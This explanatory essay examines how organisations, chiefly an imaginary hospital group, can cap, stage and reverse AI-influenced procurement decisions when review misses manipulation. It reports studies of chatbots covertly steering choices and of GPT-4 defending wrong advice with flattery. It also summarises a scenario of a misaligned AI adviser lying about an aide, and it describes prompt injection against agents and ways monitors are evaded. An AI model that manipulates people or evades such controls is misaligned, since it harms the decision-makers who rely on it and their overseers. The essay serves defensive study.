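# Limiting the damage any one AI-influenced decision can do, through caps, staging and reversibility

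## AI-influenced decisions and why review can miss manipulation

An AI-influenced decision is one that a person or institution makes relying on material that an AI system wrote, selected, ranked or summarised. A human still makes the decision, as when a finance director signs a contract after reading an AI-written summary, or a school governor picks a builder from a list that a chatbot ranked.

Most AI-influenced decisions do no harm, and many turn out better for the help. The risk arises when the source (the AI system shaping the material, the party directing it, or both) favours a particular outcome for its own reasons, and the approver, whose consent puts the decision into effect, cannot tell. Organisations can review the material to try to catch anything misleading before anyone acts on it. They can also limit the damage from a wrong decision by capping what one approval commits, releasing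 money in stages, running a trial first, or keeping the ability to reverse course. How much they need to rely on these measures depends on how often review fails, and most of the evidence on that is very recent.

### Manipulation, honest persuasion and error

Manipulation here means influence that steers a decision by misleading the decider or bypassing their judgement, whether a person or an AI system intends it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define it similarly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these withstand the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The researchers count it as a harm in itself, even where the person ends up no worse off.

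Persuasion can be very one-sided and still be honest. A glove manufacturer that writes "our gloves tear less often" and attaches the test results is persuading, even if it badly wants the sale. If it leaves out the one test its gloves failed, it is manipulating, although every sentence in the document is true.

Over many documents, a model's unintended errors, such as misreading a price of £4.10 as £1.40, should help one supplier about as often as another, unless the model has a built-in bias. Manipulation repeatedly favours the same beneficiary. But from a single document, a reviewer can't tell whether anyone or anything intended a misread price that favours the supplier.

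### Where AI-shaped text enters a hospital's purchasing

A supplier offers an imaginary hospital group a five-year contract, worth £10 million, for surgical consumables (gloves, drapes, sutures). The group also makes 1,000 purchases a year at £50,000 each, £50 million in all, and each gets far less attention than the contract.

AI-shaped text can reach the £10 million decision at several points. The supplier drafts its bid with a language model and fits the wording to the hospital's published scoring criteria. A member of the procurement staff asks an AI assistant to reduce 200 pages to a two-page summary. Another tool puts the rival bids in a comparison table. A person or the tool chooses the rows, and whether they include late deliveries may decide which supplier comes first. The supplier's account manager then sends a fluent, friendly email saying that the price holds only until Friday.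 The committee that approves the contract reads the summary and the table, but few of its members open the bid.

A careful reviewer who checks each figure in the table against the bid will catch errors and crude lies. A missing row is much harder to notice, because nothing on the page marks the gap. Uneven emphasis is also much harder to notice, as when a summary gives each of the supplier's strengths a paragraph and its product recalls half a sentence. The slant may come from the supplier, but the assistant that wrote the summary may also favour certain products because its maker earns money from them or because someone tampered with its training.

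### What experiments have found

Suppose the member of staff writes the recommendation herself, with an assistant that offers to finish her sentences. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested something close to this in two experiments with 2,582 participants, registering their plans before collecting data (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026).

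*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words, which GPT-3.5 had slanted in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read the same arguments as a plain list before writing. People with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. The plain list had a weaker effect, so something about writing alongside the suggestions added to the influence of the arguments, but the researchers do not know what. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the suggested points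 may come to mind more easily afterwards.

Few participants noticed the bias. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, which used GPT-4 and four new topics, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand. They warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. The result casts doubt on any hospital's plan to rely on a notice reading "this summary may contain bias".

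Evidence from purchases is closer to the hospital's case. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, having secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered this to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. A chatbot instructed to hide its intent steered fewer people (40.7%, still nearly twice the search page's share), but participants' average score for identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%.

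User satisfaction is no better as a warning sign. In a trial with 233 people, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025) set participants hypothetical choices and gave some of them an assistant with a hidden aim. On the financial questions, people with this manipulative assistant moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases, against 28% or 36% with a neutral assistant (the paper gives both figures). About 87% of them described the manipulative assistant as helpful.

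Screening texts for pushy or emotional language would not reliably identify the ones that change readers' minds. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Against expert persuaders

All these comparisons set AI against a neutral or weaker form of influence. Hospitals already deal with human salespeople, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them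 world champions, as well as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

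Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed and quantity. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching. Its checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of checkable claims, and less closely with the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other party had made things up.

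In a purchasing office, the same mechanism would work through volume. A source can add claims with almost no effort, but the reviewer needs time to check each one.

These experiments leave open how well AI persuasion would work on a procurement committee. They measured opinions, small gifts, free e-books and imaginary choices, mostly among paid volunteers who would never have to answer for the result. A committee has weeks to decide, several members to review the choice, rival bidders eager to point out a competitor's faults, and auditors who may ask questions later. Knowledge of the subject helped a little in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and in a separate follow-up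 the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading is somewhat reassuring when only an opinion is at stake, but less so when the committee signed a five-year contract in the first week.

The evidence on professionals is thinner. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and who tried to validate its answers as they went. When they questioned a recommendation, the model tended to defend it, even when it was wrong. It responded first with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, then with a widening mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One of the researchers, Steven Randazzo, concludes that the human ends up persuaded or worn down. Walsh doesn't say how many of the consultants gave way, so the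 study is better evidence of how the model behaved than of whether it persuaded people. Downes, commenting on the research, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. Both points are fair, but a buyer who doubts an assistant's summary and asks the assistant to justify it has still not checked it independently, and may become more confident in it for no good reason.

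### How far this could go

The strongest worry about future systems is that people will believe their lies mainly because of their good record, rather than their salesmanship. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, imagines a politician whose AI adviser has an excellent record. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. When the adviser later tells him, falsely, that a trusted aide is undermining him, he has every reason to believe it. The lie looks like the sound advice he is used to getting, and the staff and reports that seem to confirm it depend on the same AI. Anyone who checks everything works more slowly than rivals who don't. The argument concerns systems well beyond today's, able to outperform people at every kind of remote work, but its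 logic already applies on a small scale. If the hospital's assistant has written 300 accurate summaries, checking the next one seems like a waste of time, because the better the assistant is, the fewer errors each check finds.

One response to concerns about AI manipulation is that institutions already cope with biased human advisers. Experts often exaggerate the dangers in their own field and let their politics influence their advice, and governments and companies survive despite trusting them too much or too little. On this view, AI advisers will cause similar trouble and no worse, so long as decision-makers can still follow the argument and consult someone with the opposite bias. Those who are more worried answer that a human adviser reached only a few decision-makers, who did most of the thinking themselves, whereas one AI system may summarise documents for thousands of them and choose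 what they see.

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, is sceptical for other reasons. He points out that political views are hard to shift, that attention is scarce and that people discount messages they dislike. These are serious obstacles to persuasion in elections, his subject, but they protect a hospital much less, because its staff are paid to read the bids and rarely have strong beliefs about products such as surgical drapes.

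The comparison with biased advisers seems about right for the £10 million contract today, provided that people on the committee understand the market and hear from the losing bidders. It looks weaker for the 1,000 smaller purchases, where nobody commissions a second opinion and slight influences could add up. The two sides disagree about how often review will miss manipulation, though neither claims it will catch everything. The hospital has to keep buying supplies in the meantime, so it needs a procedure that is sound even if review sometimes fails and nobody knows when.

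## The argument for limiting damage instead of catching manipulation

The case for such a procedure rests on three premises:

1. Some manipulated decisions will pass review, and nobody will know which.
2. An organisation can limit in advance the damage a decision can do, using rules that don't depend on anyone reading its documents correctly.
3. Such a limit holds however skilled the manipulation is.

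If all three are true, the limit still protects the organisation when detection fails. Suppose the hospital group's payment system cannot commit more than £500,000 on one approval. That cap applies whether or not the summary that persuaded the committee was honest.

Security engineers now make this argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or making payments. They worry about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one such email, disguised as a routine message about restructuring, that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such attacks, because spotting them has become as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI therefore also restricts what a deceived agent can do, and compares the agent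 to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits the refund each one can get.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. He recommends constraining the system's actions with fixed rules that don't involve a language model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

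### Good detection and the worst case

Suppose the group takes 1,000 decisions, one of them the £10 million contract and the rest purchases of £50,000 each. A source manipulates ten of them, including the contract. A reviewer catches 90% of the manipulated decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. On average she catches nine, misses one and raises about 50 false alarms, so fewer than one in six of her flags are correct.

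Whether this is a good result depends on which decision she misses. If it is a £50,000 purchase, the group can absorb the loss. If it is the £10 million contract, she has stopped 90% of the manipulated decisions, but the nine purchases she stopped were worth £450,000 in total, only about 4% of the money at risk.

An authority cap limits how much one approval can commit. With a cap of £500,000, the decision she misses commits at most a twentieth of the contract's value.

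A better reviewer would help, but less than one might expect. If she has a 90% chance of catching each of the ten, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that she misses at least one. Raising her catch rate to 99% still leaves a chance of nearly 10%. She is also less likely to catch the contract than any other decision, because a supplier has far more to gain from it than from a box of drapes and will try hardest there.

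### What the cap leaves open

If *k* manipulated decisions get through and each can commit at most *C*, the total at risk is at most *k* × *C*. With a cap of £500,000, one miss puts £500,000 at risk, ten put £5 million at risk, and twenty bring the figure back to £10 million. The three premises don't limit *k*. The cap also doesn't affect the smaller purchases, which all fall below it, so a source that slanted every one of them could influence £50 million of spending a year.

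*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes a similar problem in terms of probability. If each of *N* actions has an independent chance *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A risk of one in 1,000 per action becomes a risk of about 63% over 1,000 actions.

A cap on spending also doesn't cap harm. A £20,000 order of sutures that come apart could injure patients, and a free stock-control program could send patient records to its supplier. Limiting these harms requires other units, such as the number of wards that use a new product or the number of records that leave the building. The limits also have to apply early, because a refund for the sutures does little for a patient whose wound has reopened. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that controlling an irreversible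 decision means preventing or constraining it before the consequences set in.

### How much review misses

The first premise requires only that detection be imperfect, and a large trial in a healthcare organisation gives some idea of how imperfect it can be. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns (fraudulent emails designed to make people click a link or give away a password) to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Staff who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. Training shown straight after a mistake reduced failures by only 1.7% on average, Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

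Two other results matter more for the hospital's purchasing. Failure rates ranged from 1.8% for the least convincing email to 30.8% for the most convincing, so a reviewer's catch rate depends on how convincing the deceiver is. Misses also accumulated over the trial. SC Magazine UK's *Research* reports that 56% of employees clicked at least one malicious link, and more than a quarter failed at least twice.

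A procurement committee has more time than these employees had, so it should do better. But it also meets manipulation less often than they met test emails, and people find rare signals harder to spot. Reviewing only AI-written documents wouldn't solve the problem, because honest suppliers use AI too. Reviewers would also struggle to identify which documents an AI wrote. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that people distinguish AI-generated content from human work with about 58% accuracy.

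Reviewers often know which decisions they couldn't check properly, so the claim that nobody knows which decisions are manipulated is a little too strong. A five-year contract with a new supplier, full of volume discounts, is much harder to verify than a repeat order of gloves at last year's price. The hospital can therefore set tighter limits where its checks are weakest.

### Who writes the rules and sorts the decisions

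The second premise fails if the source can influence the rules. *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor for AI agents that make maintenance decisions, assumes that an attacker cannot alter the monitor, since otherwise "it protects nothing". A hospital could easily break the equivalent assumption if a finance manager asked the assistant that summarises bids to draft a new procurement policy as well. The assistant might suggest a cap of £12 million for "strategic" contracts, to avoid delays. That cap would itself be an AI-influenced decision, and possibly the most valuable one to manipulate.

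In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) lets only people change an AI system's limits, however much freedom the system has within them. That is necessary, but people can be misled about a limit as easily as about a contract. It helps if a board sets the limits before any particular bid arrives, when it faces no supplier's deadline. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this point about stock exchanges, which stop trading at a level set "when everyone was calm".

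The source can also influence how people classify a decision. Several recent papers on AI agents propose sorting actions by consequence and reversibility, and treating severe or irreversible ones more strictly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes both among the properties to consider before handing over a task. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of his five criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a human. The gate's usefulness depends on sorting the actions correctly.

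These schemes need adjusting for decisions that people make. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, divide agents' actions into twelve classes. They rate drafting a memo or recommending a course of action as "fully reversible", and moving funds as irreversible. This makes sense if the concern is what the agent does by itself, since anyone can delete a draft. But deleting the two-page summary won't cancel a contract that the committee signed because of it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) offers the more useful principle that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorises it. The hospital should therefore classify the contract, and treat the summary as part of a £10 million decision.

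People can also disagree about whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 software tools into five classes according to whether someone could undo their effects. Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI system's help. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original list, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Some of the differences depended on whether outsiders might already have seen a change, or on who could reverse it. Because Sufi was checking his own project with AI help, the review is weak evidence of which ratings were right, but it does suggest that the boundaries between classes are loose enough for a source to exploit.

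For example, the supplier could describe its contract as a "framework agreement" under which the hospital need not buy anything, and put the minimum quantities in an annex. If a member of staff classifies the agreement from an AI-written summary, the limit still depends on reading the documents correctly. As a partial answer, *Removable Defects* (2026) proposes passing any unfamiliar kind of case to someone for a decision. The main remaining exposure is then dangerous cases inside a category that someone has declared safe. A cap on the damage will reduce that exposure, which better statistics won't fix. For the hospital, this means giving unclassified decisions the strictest treatment and applying some cap to every class, including the safe ones. The payment system should enforce that cap on the amounts actually committed, whatever the agreement is called.

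### Assuming a deceiver of unlimited skill

The third premise holds for a hard limit, which blocks the action, but not for a soft limit, which only warns. The approver can override a warning, and a skilled persuader will supply reasons to do so. An exceptions committee has the same weakness if it reads the same summary as the approver.

Many safeguards for AI agents are soft limits when the concern is a misled human. Waghmare and Sufi tested their scheme on recordings of agents at work, some of them under attack. Their gate would have stopped to ask for approval in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule would have stopped in 18. The 11 extra stops all depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks of information. More importantly for the hospital, the gate protects by asking a person, and in an AI-influenced decision that person is the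 one the source is trying to mislead.

Shu and Wei's main theorem has a similar gap. They argue that people can remain in control without proving that an AI system is always correct, so long as it has no authority over irreversible decisions or critical resources and can't freely expand its own powers. But the hospital's AI system has no formal authority, and a misleading summary from it can still determine what the committee signs. The proof is also informal, and its conclusion comes close to restating the assumptions.

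Assuming that a source has unlimited skill at persuasion is a useful way to test a limit. *ConfGuard* bases its main security claim on a similar assumption, that the attacker knows the monitor's thresholds and works around them. The hospital can ask what would happen if its approvers believed everything the source wanted them to believe. If the payment system would still stop them at £500,000, the cap works. A source that can break into the payment system, or bribe the person who runs it, can defeat the cap without persuading any approver, so the hospital also needs ordinary security.

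The same assumption is a poor guide to how much checking to do. If the hospital stopped looking for manipulation because it assumed it was undetectable, it would start to miss crude lies as well as clever ones, and *k* would rise. Most deceivers have limited skill, as the wide range of failure rates in the phishing trial suggests. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) rates a limit on AI agents' actions as strong protection against damage beyond the limit, provided nothing can bypass it, and leaves abuse within the limit to auditors. Someone would likewise still have to examine the hospital's £500,000.

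### Costs, false alarms, deterrence and learning

Detection takes staff time on every decision because someone has to read the documents. In the example, the reviewer also raises about 59 flags. If each takes a day to investigate, the hospital spends about 59 working days on them, including 50 on honest purchases whose suppliers have to wait.

False alarms can be much worse than that. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) examined programs that try to identify AI-written text. One program flagged 64–80% of writing that an AI had edited within the rules, and another flagged 38–49%. The programs missed more than 96% of AI-written text that a tool had disguised to sound human. Identifying manipulation is a different task from identifying who wrote a text, but there too, honest suppliers who don't hide their use of AI could attract more suspicion than a dishonest one who does.

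The hospital can apply a £500,000 cap without accusing anyone of manipulation, and the cap adds nothing to the cost of £50,000 purchases. It does add to the cost of large ones, whether honest or not. The hospital could still buy everything in the £10 million contract, but it would need 20 approvals, one each quarter for five years. If the supplier charged 2% more because it had lost the long commitment, the cap would cost £200,000, plus the committee's time. That seems a reasonable price for protection against a £10 million mistake, unless such mistakes are very rare. If one contract in 100 were manipulated and the whole £10 million were lost each time, the expected loss per contract without a cap would be £100,000, half of what the supplier would add to the price. A hospital that could survive the loss might then reasonably prefer to rely on review.

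Limits that work by requesting approval can be more disruptive than this suggests. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have interrupted 1,209 harmless runs 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times each on average. Ghanem argues that people who have to approve many actions stop paying attention, and that auditing a sample of tightly limited actions would catch more errors. Shu and Wei expect organisations to gradually loosen their limits under pressure to save time and labour. Someone may also cause interruptions deliberately. In the setting *ConfGuard* describes, an attacker who can't change a decision may still force so many referrals to humans that the agent stops doing useful work. A rival supplier could do something similar to a hospital by raising plausible doubts about every order of gloves.

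Detection has a clear advantage over a cap as a deterrent, because a supplier that the hospital catches can lose its other business, while a cap only reduces what the supplier can gain. Suppose the supplier makes a 10% profit and loses £20,000 of other business if the hospital catches it cheating. With review alone and a 90% catch rate, it has a 10% chance of making £1 million and a 90% chance of losing £20,000, so it gains £82,000 on average by cheating. With a cap and no review, it is certain to make £50,000 on the first approval. With both, it loses £13,000 on average, so the two measures together deter the supplier although neither does alone. The threat of a penalty works only if someone in control of the source fears it and the hospital can prove what happened. It does nothing about a slant that an outsider has built into the assistant.

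An organisation that detects manipulation also learns how it works. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI trains AI systems to find new attacks on its web-browsing agent, then uses the successful ones to retrain the agent and improve monitoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI doesn't promise a complete solution but expects this cycle to reduce the risk over time. David C recommends logging failed attempts because attackers usually have to refine their methods before they succeed. A hospital that catches a summary leaving out product recalls can require a row for recalls in every later comparison table. The hospital wouldn't learn this from the cap, because a manipulated order for £500,000 looks like any other order until someone notices that the gloves tear.

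Because detection reduces *k* and a cap reduces *C*, their effects multiply. Suppose there are ten manipulated contracts of £10 million each, £100 million in all. A reviewer who catches 90% of them reduces the amount at risk to £10 million on average, though in a bad year she may miss three. A cap of £500,000 per contract, without the reviewer, reduces it to £5 million in the first round of approvals. With both, the average falls to £500,000. Even if the reviewer misses everything, the first round commits no more than £5 million. Hsu and colleagues also combine caps on transactions with human approval and detailed logs, on the grounds that different controls catch different failures.

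The two measures can also interfere with each other. The cap turns one decision about the contract into 20, and the same few people have to review them all. If each quarterly approval gets ten minutes at the end of a meeting, the committee may catch less than if it had spent a fortnight reviewing the whole contract once.

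## Caps on what one decision can commit

A budget limits total spending over a period, whereas an authority cap limits what one approval can commit. One decision can therefore use up a large part of a budget. The hospital group's budget of £50 million a year for small purchases doesn't stop anyone from signing a £10 million contract. British government departments need approval even to spend money that is already in their budgets, under the rules in HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026).

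A permission determines whether someone may take a certain kind of action. A manager with permission to sign supplier contracts can sign one of any size unless a cap also applies. Requiring a second signature doesn't limit the amount either, so two people who believe the same false summary can commit as much as one could alone.

### Delegated-authority schedules

Large organisations usually write their caps into a delegated-authority schedule, a table of who may approve what, up to which value. *Standing Financial Instructions* (Wyatt and Webb, 2026) contains the schedule for Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust, part of an English hospital group. The schedule combines approval tiers, which send bigger contracts to more senior people, with procurement thresholds, which require more competition for bigger contracts.

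| Contract's lifetime value, excluding VAT | Suppliers to invite | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Under £10,000 | 1 | Associate director of procurement |
| £10,000 to £24,999 | 2 | Associate director of procurement |
| £25,000 to £149,999 | 3 | Associate director of procurement |
| £150,000 to £499,000 | 4 | Director of procurement |
| £500,000 to £999,000 | 4 | Finance lead for the hospital |
| £1 million to £1.499 million | 4 | Group chief finance officer or managing director |
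| £1.5 million to £1.999 million | 4 | Group chief finance officer |
| Over £2 million | 4 | Board |

Under this schedule, each of the example hospital's £50,000 purchases would need three quotations and one person's approval. The £10 million contract would go to the board.

The tiers cap what most people can commit. Someone who deceives the associate director of procurement can obtain a contract worth at most £149,999. But the table sets no cap for the board, so a misleading memo to the board can still cost £10 million. For the largest contracts, the schedule relies on directors noticing what their staff missed, but directors often have less time for each decision and read shorter summaries. The example hospital's £500,000 cap is stricter because it applies to every approver, including the board.

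British government policy is moving the other way. Most departments will get higher limits for 2026–27, according to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework*. HM Treasury wants the people closest to the work to take decisions at the lowest appropriate level. That should reduce delays and leave senior officials more time for the cases that still reach them, but it also increases what one misled official can commit.

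### Choosing the unit and the kind of limit

Caps are usually set in money because finance systems already record it, but an organisation can cap anything it can count. NHSBT's *Summary of Financial Delegated Limits* (2026), a draft for the organisation that runs England's blood service, includes limits on staff and time. A director can add permanent posts only up to five full-time equivalents or 2% of the directorate, whichever is lower. Hiring an agency worker for six months or more needs approval from a government panel and a minister, however low the daily rate. If the same worker returns to the role within three months, the two periods count as one.

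When limits in several units apply to one decision, the strictest should apply. HM Treasury already uses the lower limit when an item falls under more than one.

A cap also has to take effect before anyone signs, so the finance system should enforce it as a hard limit and refuse any order above the approver's authority. Trading firms build both hard and soft limits into their order-handling systems. A written rule alone may be weaker than either, because an approver can sign without looking at it.

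Wyatt and Webb require staff to disclose any breach of the rules, and the audit committee can then ratify it. HM Treasury can also approve spending after the event, if it would have agreed beforehand and the department is taking steps to prevent a repeat. But where a statute requires the Treasury's consent, spending without it stays unlawful. Retrospective approval makes sense for honest oversights but is a poor safeguard against manipulation, because the money may already have gone.

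Hard limits can do harm in emergencies. If a burst pipe ruins a hospital's sterile supplies on a Saturday, a £500,000 cap could prevent the hospital from replacing them and force surgeons to cancel operations. The hospital could set a separate emergency limit in advance, covering a few days' use of listed items. That is safer than letting an approver lift the cap whenever a memo describes the matter as urgent.

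### Who works out the size, and what counts

The person asking for approval usually knows most about the decision but may want its size to look small, so someone else should calculate the size. Under the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, public bodies estimate the value of their own contracts and must not use their discretion to escape the Act's requirements. That ban depends on intention, so an official who underestimates a contract because they believe a misleading summary hasn't broken it. Schedule 3 of the Act helps a little by requiring the public body to consider every material fact available to it. A minimum quantity in an annex would presumably count as one, but an auditor may only point this out after the hospital has signed.

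The amount counted against a cap should be the whole commitment. Wyatt and Webb treat a five-year contract at £25,000 a year as a £125,000 contract, so a low annual price doesn't put it in a lower tier. HM Treasury also uses whole-life cost, and takes the upper figure where the amount could vary. If the cost of an approved project later rises above the limit, the department has to seek consent for the whole cost, including what it has already spent.

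Even the treatment of tax can decide whether a contract fits under a cap. The Salisbury tiers exclude VAT, while the British government's *Guidance* on valuing contracts, updated in March 2026, tells public bodies to include it. A contract priced at £450,000 before VAT costs £540,000 with VAT at 20%, so it would pass a £500,000 cap only if the cap excluded VAT.

Guarantees are easy to overlook because they cost nothing when someone signs them. If the hospital guarantees a supplier's £3 million loan, it pays only if the supplier defaults, but it could then owe the full amount. NHSBT has no authority to approve guarantees or indemnities and must send them all to the health department. The simplest rule for the hospital's cap is to count each guarantee at the most it could cost.

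The source may also be able to influence which measure applies. NHS England's *Addendum to the capital investment and property business case approval guidance* replaces limits on whole-life cost with separate limits on capital and running costs. Some hospital trusts have a £100 million limit on equipment and buildings they finance themselves. A service that supplies and maintains equipment can instead fall under a £150 million limit on running costs. Advice that favours one arrangement could therefore determine whether a £120 million project needs outside approval.

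Organisations also have to decide how to handle a proposal that exceeds the cap. They can refuse it, send it to someone more senior, or divide it into parts that each need a fresh approval. Sending it to someone more senior may improve the chance of catching manipulation, but it doesn't reduce the loss if that person is also deceived. Only refusing or dividing the proposal keeps the amount at risk below the cap.

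### Small price, large consequences

The free stock-control program that sends patient records to its supplier would fall in Salisbury's lowest tier because its price is zero. UK procurement law addresses a related problem in concession contracts, where the supplier earns money by exploiting the service, as a toll bridge operator does. A public body values such a contract at the most the supplier could expect to receive, including non-monetary revenue. Valued the same way, the "free" software would have a substantial price. But few people could say what 200,000 patient records are worth, so a cap on the number of records would be easier to apply, with a lower cap for records that identify patients.

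A change to a dosing guideline may cost almost nothing and affect thousands of people. If an AI-written review of the research persuades a medicines committee to raise the starting dose of a blood-thinning drug, 3,000 patients a year might receive the new dose. The hospital could cap the number of patients who receive it at, for example, 50 until the committee approves the change again. But if the review was right, the cap keeps the other patients on a worse dose for longer. Clinicians should help set this cap because it could injure patients, whereas a cap on spending mostly risks delay and higher prices.

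A £40,000 contract for barcode labels can commit a hospital to spending more than £40,000. If only the supplier's own scanners can read the labels, the hospital may have to keep buying those scanners for years. The cost of leaving the contract, including new labels, scanners and software at every site, is a better measure of its size than the purchase price. Shu and Wei similarly define irreversible decisions by the physical, strategic, legal, financial or political cost of reversing them.

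The supplier could dispute any estimate of that cost, so a rule about the type of contract may work better. HM Treasury requires departments to consider whether they need its consent for a purchase that binds the government to certain terms, even with no minimum spend. NHSBT is likely to class a contract to sell its own services as high-risk if it includes exclusivity or transfers intellectual property. High-risk contracts go to the chief executive whatever their value. These rules still depend on somebody finding the relevant clause.

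Hiring may be the hardest case, because the hospital can't split an appointment into smaller commitments. An AI tool might rank the applicants for head of procurement, a job that pays £80,000 a year. Five years' salary comes to £400,000, which is below the cap, yet the successful applicant might approve much of the £50 million that the hospital spends on small purchases each year. NHSBT's staffing limits wouldn't help, since they restrict the number of posts and not the power attached to them. The hospital could limit that power by letting the new manager approve no more than £25,000 at a time for the first six months, though the manager could still influence colleagues.

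### When the memo calls the decision routine

A misleading memo might describe the £10 million contract as "a routine renewal of our glove supply, first order £45,000". If the hospital used Salisbury's tiers and accepted that description, one person could approve the contract.

The source can exploit exceptions in the rules by getting a purchase described as one that qualifies. Wyatt and Webb don't require new competition when an existing contract covers the need and the extra spending makes no material difference to it. A change of scope or an increase of 20% or more, for example, would be material. They also allow direct purchases under some national agreements. Both exceptions save honest buyers a lot of work, but each depends on someone describing the purchase correctly.

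Categories that rely on judgement are also vulnerable. HM Treasury never delegates authority over spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", however small the amount. (Repercussive spending sets a precedent or creates pressure to spend elsewhere.) This is a sensible way to catch cheap decisions with large consequences, but the official in charge has to recognise that a decision falls into one of these categories, and HM Treasury accepts that novelty is subjective. A fluent memo could make a new arrangement seem familiar by listing other organisations that use it.

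Fixed lists and strict defaults leave less room for this. HM Treasury names some items that always need its consent, such as unusual financial transactions that impose lasting commitments. It also sets criteria in advance for certain kinds of spending. A department must refer any transaction that fails one of these criteria to the Treasury before committing itself, under the *Delegated authority guidance expenditure categories subject to specific controls*.

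The best defence is to calculate size from records that the source cannot write to. The hospital can accept a contract as a "renewal" only if its own purchase ledger shows an earlier contract with that supplier for the same goods. It can count patients from the pharmacy system and patient records from the database that holds them. To limit spending, it can insert its own clause into every contract, stating that it will owe no more than a fixed sum without new written approval. A lawyer should ensure that this clause overrides the rest of the contract, including the annexes. These checks are much less useful if the AI system that wrote the memo also maintains the ledger.

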